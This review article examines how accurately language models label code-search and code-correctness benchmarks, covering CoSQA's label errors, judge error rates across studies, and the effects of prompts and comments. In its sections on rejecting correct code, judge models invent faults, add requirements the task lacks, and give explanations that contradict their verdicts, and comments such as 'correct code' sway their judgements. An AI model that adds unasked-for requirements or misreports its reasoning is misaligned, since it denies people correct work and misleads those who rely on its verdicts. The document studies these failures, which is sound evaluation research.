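# Language models as annotators of benchmark labels: how accurate they are when they only read code, and what running tests changes

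## What is a benchmark label, and when is it correct?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In many benchmarks, each item is a query-answer pair with a label, which is a recorded judgment of whether the answer does what the query asks. For example, code search is the task of finding existing code that fits a description in ordinary language. The query might be "python check if path is absolute path or relative path", and the answer is a function. The label is 1 if the function satisfies the query and 0 if it does not. The annotator is whoever or whatever assigns the label, which can be a person, a language model, or a pipeline of models and other software.

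### From labels to a score

CoSQA, a dataset of web queries and Python functions, shows two common ways of turning labels into numbers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *CoSQA*, set one task in which a system sees a single pair and predicts its label. The score is accuracy, the share of predictions that equal the recorded labels. In their other task the system gets only the query and must rank a fixed collection of 6,267 functions, and the score depends on how high it places the function that carries a 1 for that query. For $Q$ queries the measure is the mean reciprocal rank,

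$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_i$ is the position of the labelled function for query $i$. First place earns 1, second place 0.5, tenth place 0.1. CodeBERT, a small language model for code, reached 0.54 on this task after training on CoSQA, and 0.65 with an additional training method that Huang and colleagues proposed.

Neither calculation takes into account how the code behaves. Suppose a system ranks a working function first and the function labelled 1, which doesn't work, fourth. The system scores only 0.25, even though its first answer is better than the official one. Labels can also be incomplete. If the collection holds two working functions and the annotators looked at only one, the other is a missing positive, a correct answer without a label, and the scoring rule counts it as wrong. Other ranking measures weight the positions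 differently (normalised discounted cumulative gain, for example, gives a relevant result less credit the lower it ranks), but they all take the labels as given.

### Relevant code and working code

Take the query "python remove duplicates from list and keep order" and two candidate functions:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    """Remove duplicates from a list."""
    return list(set(items))

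def dedupe(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

Given the list `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, `dedupe` returns `[3, 1, 2]`. In the standard Python interpreter, `remove_duplicates` returns `[1, 2, 3]`, because a set does not record the order in which its items were added. Both functions have topical relevance, meaning that they concern the subject of the query. Only `dedupe` is a functional match, meaning that it does everything the query asks for when it runs. However, `remove_duplicates` looks like the better answer because its name and description repeat the words of the query. Without "and keep order" in the query, both functions would be correct, so a label applies to a specific pair of query and code.

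A short test program would separate the two. It would call the candidate on chosen inputs and check the results, in this case that `[3, 1, 3, 2]` comes back as `[3, 1, 2]`. The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. Here the oracle is a person's reading of the query, but it could also be another program that already gives correct answers. A test with a bad oracle can reject good code or accept bad code, and it will make the same mistake every time it runs.

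Two fields use the word "semantic" differently. In "semantic code search" it refers to similarity of meaning rather than shared keywords. Typically, a model turns the query and the function into lists of numbers and compares them. In programming-language theory, the semantics of a program is its behaviour, roughly what it computes for each input. The two functions above are similar in the search sense but differ in the programming-language sense. In annotation, a semantic judgement is a label that someone decides by reading the query and the answer, without running any code.

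### Errors and agreement

An annotator can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is a label of 1 on an answer that does not satisfy the query, and a false rejection is a label of 0 on an answer that does. The accuracy of the annotator combines them:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections}}{\text{all labelled pairs}}$$

Accuracy combines false acceptances and false rejections, so it can be high even when the labels are useless. If 20 of 100 pairs are functional matches, an annotator that labels every pair 0 makes no false acceptances and 20 false rejections, which gives it an accuracy of 80%.

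Accuracy also requires somebody to know the right labels already. Where nobody does, researchers usually measure whether annotators agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who both write 0 most of the time will agree often without looking. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same 1s and 0s were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 pairs out of 100. If the agreed labels are 45 ones and 45 zeros, alpha is about 0.80. If they are 5 ones and 85 zeros, alpha is only about 0.45, despite the same raw agreement. Alpha cannot detect a shared mistake. For example, if three annotators all forget that converting a list to a set loses its order, they will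 agree perfectly on the wrong label.

### How the labels came about

The easiest labels to produce need no annotator. For *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected about 6 million functions from public code repositories on GitHub. About 2.3 million of them came with documentation, a short description (in Python, a docstring) that a programmer attaches to a function. After filtering, the first paragraph of each description served as a query, and the function it described was the right answer. At test time, a system had to pick that function out of a set that included 999 others, which were all assumed to be wrong.

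Husain and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of this approach. Often the same person writes the code and its description at about the same time, and so uses the same words in both, which a stranger typing into a search engine would not do. Some descriptions are also out of date, which makes even the implied label of 1 false.

They therefore added a second, much smaller test with 99 queries, drawn from common searches on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and 4,026 judgements by volunteers with programming experience. The judgements run from 0 (totally irrelevant) to 3 (an exact match, which the searcher would copy with minor changes). Under the instructions, annotators did not have to be certain the code was correct, and some marked down working code because it was hard to read or insecure. On the 891 pairs with more than one judgement, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (another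 chance-corrected measure) of 0.47. The grades are a reasonable measure of how useful code is to a searcher, but they don't reliably show whether it works. Of the 2,089 judgements on Python code, 26% are a 3 and another 26% are a 2 (a strong match, which does "more or less" what the searcher wanted), so about a quarter would count as correct if only a 3 qualifies, and about half if a 2 does too.

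CoSQA was an attempt to collect real queries and direct verdicts at a larger scale. Huang and colleagues took queries containing the word "python" from Bing's logs and used keyword rules to discard those that were not searches for code. For each remaining query, they used a CodeBERT model to pick the function whose vector was closest to the query's, and they dropped any pair with a similarity below 0.5. So in every pair that human annotators saw, the code already resembled the query somewhat, whether or not it was right. This probably made the annotators' job harder, because the obviously wrong candidates had been removed.

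More than 100 people with programming knowledge labelled the pairs, at least three to a pair. Under the guidelines, they were to weigh the query against the function's documentation, header and body, and could discuss cases and search the web. The procedure did not include running the code. Huang and colleagues removed pairs on which the annotators agreed poorly and kept 20,604 labels, with an average alpha of 0.63. Agreement on the full set, before this removal, would have been lower.

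The rule behind those labels is looser than functional match. A function that does more than the query requires gets a 1, which is reasonable. A function that meets no more than half of the demands gets a 0, such as one that only reads a file when the query specifies reading and writing. But a function also gets a 1 if it meets "a certain category" of the demand. The guidelines' example is the query "python measure distance between 2 points", paired with a function that returns the squared distance. For points at (0, 0) and (3, 4), the distance is 5 and the function returns 25. The guidelines count the function as correct because they treat squared distance as another category of distance.

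Labels of this kind are expensive, and by 2024 researchers were using language models to produce them. *Optimizing Code Retrieval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Query4Code, a dataset of 237,200 query-code pairs from 12,300 repositories, more than eleven times the size of CoSQA. A model reads a function, writes an explanation of it, and then writes a query that a user might have typed to find it, whereas the usual method starts with a query and looks for code to fit it. A model then checks each pair by sorting it into one of four classes, and the dataset keeps only pairs in the top two.

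Li and colleagues put most of their effort into helping the model understand the code it reads. In a preliminary study of 100 repositories, they found that models wrote worse queries for functions that call other functions in the same repository, and often misunderstood rarely used outside libraries. Their method therefore describes each called function before its caller and looks up documentation for unpopular libraries on the web, but it never runs the code. The four classes in the final check follow CoSQA's guidelines for human annotators, including the rule that accepts a function for satisfying a certain category of the demand.

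### How good were the human labels?

CoSQA's human labels are a poor standard for judging models, although the most quoted number about the dataset's quality is less reliable than people usually assume.

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a successor dataset that reuses CoSQA's queries, reports that around 51% of those queries are paired in CoSQA with code that does not match them. The figure appears in one sentence of the introduction to the paper's first version, from June 2024, with no sample size, procedure or mention of who did the checking. In that version, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, labelled the new dataset by reading each pair; the pipeline that writes and runs tests belongs to a later version. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival benchmark named CoREB, describes the 51% as a finding "under functional verification",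 but the first version of *CoSQA+* reports no such verification of CoSQA's pairs.

A more basic problem with reading the 51% as an error rate is that a mismatched pair is not necessarily mislabelled. CoSQA deliberately includes pairs labelled 0, and that label is correct when the function does not match the query. The sentence in Gong and colleagues does not exclude such pairs, and Huang and colleagues did not publish the counts of 1s and 0s that a reader would need to subtract them. Some of the 51%, perhaps much of it, could be pairs that the original annotators correctly rejected. Xue and colleagues therefore claim more than their source does when they put "51% mislabeled pairs" in a heading.

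The two datasets also apply different rules. Gong and colleagues give a 1 only to code that satisfies the whole query, so the squared-distance function's label changes from 1 to 0 even though nobody misread the function. Their small trial suggests that the looser rule is harder to apply consistently. When three experienced programmers labelled 100 pairs, their agreement (alpha) was 0.354 under a rule that accepts code meeting half of the query's demands and 0.607 under exact match.

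Another comparison in the same version avoids the difficulty with the 0s. Gong and colleagues took 1,000 queries for which both datasets had a function labelled 1 and asked programmers which function met more of the query's demands. The programmers preferred the new dataset's function 62.9% of the time. Many queries evidently had better answers than CoSQA's, but CoSQA's functions could still be correct.

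The best evidence is a small manual review by Xue and colleagues of 80 pairs from CoSQA's test set for code search. Huang and colleagues had kept only pairs labelled 1 in that set, so any wrong label is a false acceptance. The reviewers judged about 37.5% of the pairs (30) to be clear mislabels, with code that does the opposite of what the query asks or something unrelated. They called another 22.5% (18) weak or tangential matches and found about 40% (32) reasonable. If the 80 were a random draw, the share of clear mislabels in the whole test set of 500 would be roughly 28% to 48%, and even the low end is a lot of wrong answers for a test set. The count of weak matches depends most on the labelling rules, since some of them would be correct under CoSQA's guidelines. The reviewers also had a competing benchmark to offer, and they judged the pairs by reading code, as the original annotators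 had.

Xue and colleagues give examples of labels that seem wrong even by a lenient standard. For the query "python making string lower case", the official answer is a function that converts text to CamelCase, the style that joins words and capitalises each one. For "python check file is readonly", it is a function that tests whether the user has permission to read the file. Xue and colleagues call this the opposite of read-only, which is slightly inaccurate. The function returns true for read-only files but also for files that the user can overwrite, so it cannot answer the question. For "how to make seconds to time in python", the official answer is `time2seconds`, which performs the inverse conversion.

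Husain and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that a search could return the inverse of the requested function, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string". They attributed this to the search models that proposed the candidates. In CoSQA, at least three people reviewed a candidate of the same kind, and its final label was 1.

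## How accurate are models that label code by reading it, and what mistakes do they make?

Language models that label code by reading it accept some incorrect code and reject some correct code, as human annotators do. Researchers usually count these errors by comparing a model's verdicts with test results. Published accuracies range from about 50%, which is no better than random guessing, to about 95%. They are hard to compare because the data and scoring differ as well as the models.

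### Accuracy and the mix of answers

One difference is the share of correct code in the data. Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the annotator labels 1, and let $r$ be the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it labels 0. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-a)$$

An annotator's accuracy depends on how much of the code in the dataset is correct, even when its error rates stay the same. For example, an annotator that accepts 5% of wrong code and rejects 50% of correct code is 86% accurate on a dataset where a fifth of the answers are correct, but 59% accurate on one where four fifths are.

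Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by giving both error rates the same weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{a+r}{2}$$

The chance level for balanced accuracy is 50% on any dataset, because an annotator that ignores the code scores 50% however often it answers 1. However, balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error an annotator makes more often. Swapping the 5% and 50% error rates in the example leaves the score at 72.5%, although one annotator would accept half of the broken answers and the other would reject half of the working ones.

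Accuracy can mislead when most programs belong to one class. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to sort 1,860 programs, which other models had written for programming-contest problems, into three classes: correct, not valid Python, and faulty in some other way. Only 9.57% of the programs were correct, and 81.18% were in the last class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 80.11% of the programs correctly, slightly fewer than if it had always chosen the last class. But on macro F1, which counts each class equally, Claude scored 50.83, while always choosing the last class would score 29.87. The models in that study have since been superseded, but later studies still report plain accuracy.

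### Picking the correct answer out of two

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, has 5,352 pairs of answers drawn from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and the judge must pick the correct one without running anything, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most pairs are programs, either written from scratch or repaired after a failure, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The other 840 pairs are test cases, and the judge must pick the one with the right expected output.

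Jiang and colleagues showed each pair to 26 judges in both orders and averaged the results, because the order alone could change a judge's accuracy substantially. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer clearly beat the others. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, did better than some models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. Accuracy also depended on which models wrote the wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on an older benchmark, where weaker models wrote them, but noticeably less accurate on CodeJudgeBench, where strong models wrote wrong answers with subtler bugs.

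Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, report the accuracy of two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a sample of these pairs. Asked directly, the models chose correctly 73.4% of the time overall, with 94.3% on easy pairs, 75.0% on medium ones and 45.1% on hard ones. Accuracy on hard pairs is below chance because Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if few of the best judges got it right. This definition groups the pairs that mislead models as hard and those that don't as easy, so the overall figure is a better measure of accuracy than the other three.

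Aly and colleagues also tried to improve on the direct verdict by dividing the reading among three agents. The first forms an opinion of a solution, the second turns that opinion into claims to check, and the third checks the claims without seeing the original reasoning. The second and third agents had no evidence that the first lacked. Accuracy fell to 20.7%, mostly because the system kept declaring ties, which counted as misses. It asked the same questions about both solutions in 76.6% of comparisons, and the third agent agreed with 80.7% of the claims it checked.

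Even the direct results probably overstate how accurate models are as annotators. When one of two answers is guaranteed to be correct, a judge can pick the less suspicious one. An annotator labelling a query-answer pair has only one answer and no guarantee that it is correct. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did worse when they scored each answer separately.

### Judging one answer at a time

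In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the harder task of judging 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions written for problems from the benchmark CoderEval. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The researchers first dropped problems whose official solution failed its own tests and problems whose tests a dummy function could pass.

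GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it agreed poorly with the tests. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, where 0 is chance agreement. It accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. The published error rates and bias figures together suggest that about 40% of the Java functions were correct. If so, GPT-4-turbo was right about 59% of the time on Java, roughly what it would have scored by rejecting every function. The results are also dated, since GPT-4-turbo and the other judges, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, are several generations old.

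Crupi and colleagues report that the judges underrate human-written code and overrate model-written code, which could matter for code search, where people wrote most of the candidate functions. Part of this is an artefact of their measure, which subtracts the test result from the verdict. All the human-written functions were correct, so a judge could underrate them but never overrate them. A gap remains when only correct functions are compared. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written Java functions and, by the same back-calculation, only about a fifth of the correct model-written ones. But models mostly succeed on the easier problems, so their correct functions may have been easier to judge.

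In a more recent study, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models from 2025, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then answer in one word whether each of their own programs was correct. Balanced accuracy ranged from 57.2% to 74.4%, depending on the model, benchmark and programming language. The one-word format puts gpt-oss-20b at a disadvantage because it normally reasons before answering. Campos and colleagues turned this reasoning off because it would have used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

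The best results come from *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), which also covers the newest model in any of these studies. The researchers gave 14 models 500 tasks, each consisting of a C program and a property such as "always terminates" or "never accesses memory it shouldn't". The property held in exactly half of the tasks. The true answers come from formal verification tools, which account for all possible inputs, whereas a test checks only some. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the tasks where the property held and 92.0% of those where it didn't. Every model was right on at least 84% of the tasks where the property held, but four were right on fewer than half of those where it didn't.

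The table counts a program as correct if it has the property. The error rates for Campos and colleagues are calculated from their published acceptance rates and balanced accuracies.

| Study | Judge | Code | Share correct | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | CoderEval, Java | about 40% | 50% | 28% | 61% |
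| Campos and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 55% | 31% | 20% | 74% |
| Campos and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench (practical tasks with libraries) | 40% | 65% | 18% | 58% |
| Campos and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | 80% | 24% | 50% | 63% |
| Campos and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench | 46% | 32% | 45% | 62% |
| Bayer and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | C programs | 50% | 61% | 3% | 68% |
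| Bayer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | C programs | 50% | 16% | 5% | 90% |
| Bayer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | C programs | 50% | 8% | 2% | 95% |

Newer models are evidently better at this, but the 95% figure does not apply directly to labelling code search data. Bayer and colleagues defined each property precisely, sometimes in a whole paragraph. A search query is only a few words long, so the annotator has to work out what would satisfy it.

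### Agreement on code search results

In *Which Programming Language and Model Work Best With LLM-as-a-Judge For Code Retrieval?*, Roberts and Roberts (2025) indexed libraries of data structures in C, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, ran a list of questions through three search methods, and labelled the top ten results themselves. They then had small or fast models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Nova Lite and Llama 4, label the same results. Agreement between model and human labels ranged from a kappa of −0.31, which is worse than chance, to 0.36, and many values were close to zero.

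The labels in this study record topical relevance. For the question "what methods are available for a Stack?", any function belonging to the stack counts as relevant, so low agreement with the labels doesn't show that the models misread what the code does. The two authors also often disagreed with each other, so no model could agree closely with both. They agreed on between 49.85% and 83.97% of results, depending on the language and search method. Kappa, computed from their published counts, is about 0.02 where raw agreement was lowest and 0.26 where it was highest, because most results in the latter case were irrelevant and chance agreement was likely. The highest kappa, for C with keyword search, is about 0.50.

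Roberts and Roberts also used an automatic translator to convert Python functions from CoSQA into C, which produced 9,021 pairs. Four models labelled these pairs, and their labels matched the original human labels between 49.5% and 53.9% of the time. Roberts and Roberts consider this a viable starting point because it is about as high as the lowest agreement between the two of them. This is a weak standard, because their lowest agreement was no better than chance. Labelling every pair 0 would have matched 53.6% of the human labels, a higher rate than three of the four models achieved.

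Two models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. Nova Lite (53.9% accurate) rejected 76% of the pairs that people had labelled 1 and accepted 20% of those labelled 0, while Llama 4 (49.5%) rejected 29% and accepted 69%. These results are not good evidence of how well the models read code, because the translation dropped type information and many of CoSQA's own labels are wrong. However, 54% of CoSQA's labels in this subset are 0, so correct rejections could account for much or all of the 51% mismatch that *CoSQA+* reports.

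### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran the most direct experiment on the balance between the two errors. They took more than 700 small Python tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one, so half of the programs were correct. The HumanEval bugs come from an existing collection of deliberately inserted faults. For MBPP, they joined published buggy fragments to the rest of the official solution. QuixBugs supplies a faulty and a corrected version of each program.

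Jin and Chen had five models read each task description with one of its programs and say whether the program met the requirement. They used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and the next also asked for a brief reason. The longest asked the model, if it answered no, to explain the problem in detail and then repair the code. The table gives error rates for the shortest and longest prompts.

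| Model | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: buggy code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 35.9% → 87.9% | 3.7% → about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 6.6% → 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 10.3% → 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% | 3.6% → 1.9% |
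| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 5.3% → 4.3% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in HumanEval and MBPP. The longest prompt made all of them stricter, and GPT-4o changed most. On HumanEval, its false rejections rose from 43 to 120 and its false acceptances fell from 4 to none, which lowered its balanced accuracy from 86% to 63%. Asking for a brief reason produced most of the change, raising the false rejection rate to 58.5%.

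The intermediate prompt affected models differently. On HumanEval, it raised Mistral Small's false acceptance rate from 6.7% to 14.6%. False acceptance rates were highest on QuixBugs, reaching 40% for Mistral Small, but QuixBugs has only 40 tasks, so each task changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Jin and Chen present the results as a challenge to the assumption that asking for an explanation makes a model more accurate. That interpretation is weakened by the order of the steps, because both of the longer prompts put the verdict first. A model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have informed it. The experiment shows the effect of telling a model to expect faults. It does not show that reasoning before the verdict makes a model less accurate, and the models that reasoned first did best in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Jin and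 Chen do acknowledge that a prompt may signal a different standard of judgement.

They also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections, pooled over all five models, by the main complaint:

| Complaint | What the model asserts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no input that would show it | 48.2% |
| Added requirement | The code breaks a rule that the task does not contain | 14.1% |
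| Boundary error | The code is off by one or mishandles a limit, when it is in fact right | 13.2% |
| Misread specification | The code violates a condition that the model has misunderstood | 11.7% |

The models rarely complained about style or speed, so they were not simply enforcing good coding practice. The "logic error" category covers nearly half of the cases but explains little, because it means only that the code is wrong. The models gave their reasons after their verdicts, so those reasons may not be what caused the rejections.

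Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, it rejected the code and then described it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 such cases, and in most of them it accepted the code and then listed faults. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation named the right symptom (usually that the output would be wrong) 98% of the time, but the right type of bug only 59% of the time. GPT-4o also checked the explanations in both analyses, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

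In the sample that Crupi and colleagues examined by hand, 33% of the false rejections involved an invented fault, either in a statement that did not appear in the function or in a supposedly missing requirement that the code met. Another 19% came from misunderstanding what a statement does.

Jin and Chen tried to undo the false rejections by running code. When a model rejected a program and offered a repair, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. If the original passed, they usually overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose slightly. The method is of limited use to an annotator because the benchmark's own tests already determine the label. The official solutions should pass those tests, so many of the remaining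 rejections presumably came from GPT-4o's extra tests failing correct code.

That part of the study also indicates how noisy the error rates are. It reports the longest prompt's error rates again, before any correction, and they differ from the first set by up to 12.5 points without explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 26.2% to 36.0% could therefore be noise, but GPT-4o's 47-point rise is far too big for that.

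### Vague task descriptions

Some of the false rejections on MBPP may come from reasonable readings of an unclear task. A HumanEval task is a function header with documentation, often including examples, whereas an MBPP task is typically one sentence. Suppose the sentence is "Write a function to find the second largest number in a list" and the list is `[5, 5, 3]`. The answer could be 5 or 3. If the official solution returns 3, a judge that expects 5 will reject it, which counts as a false rejection. The benchmark's tests would show which reading its writers intended, but the judges saw only the description and the code.

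None of these studies measured how often this happens. Jin and Chen mention alternative readings as a general threat to their results but do not estimate the effect. Comparing the two benchmarks gives a rough idea. With the shortest prompt, every model rejected more correct code on MBPP than on HumanEval. The difference was 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10 for GPT-4o, 17 for Llama, 25 for Mistral Small and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If vague descriptions caused the whole difference, they would account for about a quarter of the false rejections by Gemini and GPT-4o on MBPP, and more than half of Claude's. The real share could be higher or lower, because the benchmarks differ in other ways and HumanEval has unclear tasks too.

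The spread between models suggests that vague descriptions are only part of the cause. All five models read the same descriptions, so some must be more likely than others to reject code when a description is unclear. Ambiguity can also lead a model to accept incorrect code. Crupi and colleagues traced 27% of the false acceptances in their sample to ambiguous requirements, and they did not regard these as real failures by the judge. A proper test would rewrite the MBPP descriptions to state the missing conventions and then ask the same models again.

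MBPP is probably a better guide to code search than HumanEval, because web queries are at least as vague as MBPP's problem descriptions. For example, the query "How to make seconds to time in python" does not specify the time format, so a strict annotator could reject nearly any function for using the wrong one.

### Missing bugs

Bayer and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In one run of all 14 models, the models missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the 14, classified the missed violations by cause:

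- In 44%, the model overlooked the input or path through the program that triggers the bug.
- In 27%, it found the bug and dismissed it.
- In 19%, it made an error of arithmetic or logic.
- In 8%, it confused "some" with "all", for example by arguing that a loop can end when the question was whether it always ends.

The remaining 1% were superficial answers.

In one example of dismissal, a program clears 41 bytes of memory for a 40-byte structure. The model Devstral 2 worked out both sizes and noticed the extra byte, but accepted the program because the write would land on memory the program could use anyway and would probably not cause a crash. That may be true, but the task defined any access outside the structure as a violation. The model read the code correctly but applied a looser standard than the one it was given. Dismissal is therefore a troubling error for labelling, because a better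 reader of code would not necessarily avoid it.

Models miss a larger share of violations in longer programs. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 83% in programs of more than 100 lines, compared with 92% overall. Most functions in a code search dataset are short, so models labeling them should miss less.

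### Why judges lean in different directions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both experiments and erred in opposite directions, so a model does not have a fixed tendency to accept or reject code. With Jin and Chen's shortest prompt, it rejected 26% to 59% of correct programs and accepted 2% to 7% of buggy ones. In Bayer and colleagues' experiment, it rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 16% of buggy ones.

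The question the model is asked is a likely reason for the difference. Jin and Chen asked whether the code met the requirement, and almost anything can count as failing to meet it. Bayer and colleagues asked about one defined property and told the models to approve the program even if it had other problems, so a model had to find a specific fault to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that code judges are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt design.

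Accuracy also depends on the kind of bug. Crupi and colleagues inserted small faults into functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted, and it then rejected 97% of the altered Python functions. In the main experiment, where most of the mistakes were made by the models that wrote the code, it rejected only 65% of the wrong Python functions. Some of the difference reflects a general tendency to reject code, since GPT-4-turbo also rejected 36% of the functions after harmless rewrites. Even so, the low false acceptance rates that Jin and Chen report on HumanEval, where the bugs were also inserted, may underestimate how often models accept code with more natural mistakes.

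Models differ even when the question is the same. Under one prompt from Campos and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted too many programs (72% of its BigCodeBench set, where 40% were correct), and gpt-oss-20b accepted too few (45% of its LiveCodeBench set, where 80% were correct). Qwen3-Coder-30B was also among the most lenient models in the C experiment, where it missed 61% of violations.

A low false acceptance rate can still produce many bad labels when correct answers are scarce. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels 1,000 query-answer pairs, of which 200 are functional matches, with the error rates it had on MBPP under the shortest prompt. It would accept 83 of the matches and miss the other 117. It would also accept about 53 of the 800 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of under 7%. Its accuracy would be 83%, compared with 80% for rejecting every answer, and about 39% of the answers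 it accepted would be wrong.

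## Do models judge by resemblance instead of behaviour?

The usual explanation for these errors is that a language model compares the words of the query with the words of the code and pays too little attention to what the code does. In *CoSQA+*, Gong and colleagues similarly write that models tend to focus on similarity of meaning rather than on execution logic. Their evidence is that a pipeline that runs tests labels pairs more accurately than a single model that reads them. That comparison doesn't identify the cause, because a model could also misread a loop or demand something that the query never mentioned, and running tests would help with those errors too.

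In the strong version of this explanation, the label depends only on how much the answer resembles the query. In the weak version, resemblance influences the label, but behaviour matters too. If either version is true, labels should change when researchers change the names or comments in the code but keep its behaviour fixed. If the strong version is true, labels should also stay the same when researchers change the behaviour but keep the text almost fixed.

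### Changing names and comments but not behaviour

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each problem. They deleted all the comments and had six models judge each solution against the problem description, reasoning before the verdict. Then they repeated the test with cosmetic changes to the same solutions. The table gives the Python results, and each cell shows the share of correct programs accepted, then the share of wrong programs accepted. If a model ignored appearance, neither share would change across its row.

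| Judge | Original | Comment reading "correct code" | Comments that misdescribe the code | Random 24-letter variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% / 37% | 92% / 49% | 61% / 18% | 87% / 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% / 37% | 88% / 48% | 69% / 24% | 84% / 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% / 19% | 83% / 35% | 49% / 15% | 73% / 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% / 17% | 83% / 42% | 25% / 7% | 50% / 18% |

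The misdescribing comments made the code seem to be about some other task, and every model accepted less of it, as the resemblance explanation predicts. Random variable names remove words that the code might share with the problem description, so they should also have lowered acceptance, but it rose in 80% of the cases that Moon and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more code even when the random names had only two letters, and longer names raised its acceptance further. Adding eight functions that the program never calls increased the same model's acceptance of wrong code from 37% to 53%.

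So appearance matters, but some of its effect is unrelated to resemblance to the query. Gemini seems to have favoured longer code. The renaming may also have removed little useful information, because contest programmers tend to use short, uninformative names. Text outside the code can have a similar influence. *Bias in the Loop* had a judge pick the better of two candidates. Adding distracting material to the prompt, without changing the candidates, lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test cases from 77.5% to 62.5%.

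Most of these changes raised or lowered acceptance of correct and wrong code together. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on Python was 73.9% with the original code, 71.6% with the "correct code" comment and 71.5% with the misdescribing comments, so it could still tell correct programs from wrong ones almost as well as before. The experiment treated every program the same way, but in a code search dataset some functions have flattering names and descriptions and others have none, so the same influence could lead a model to rate a wrong function above a correct one.

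Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases, without running them, before giving its verdict. The misdescribing comments then lowered its acceptance of correct code by 3 points instead of 11. The "correct code" comment had nearly the same effect as before, and balanced accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

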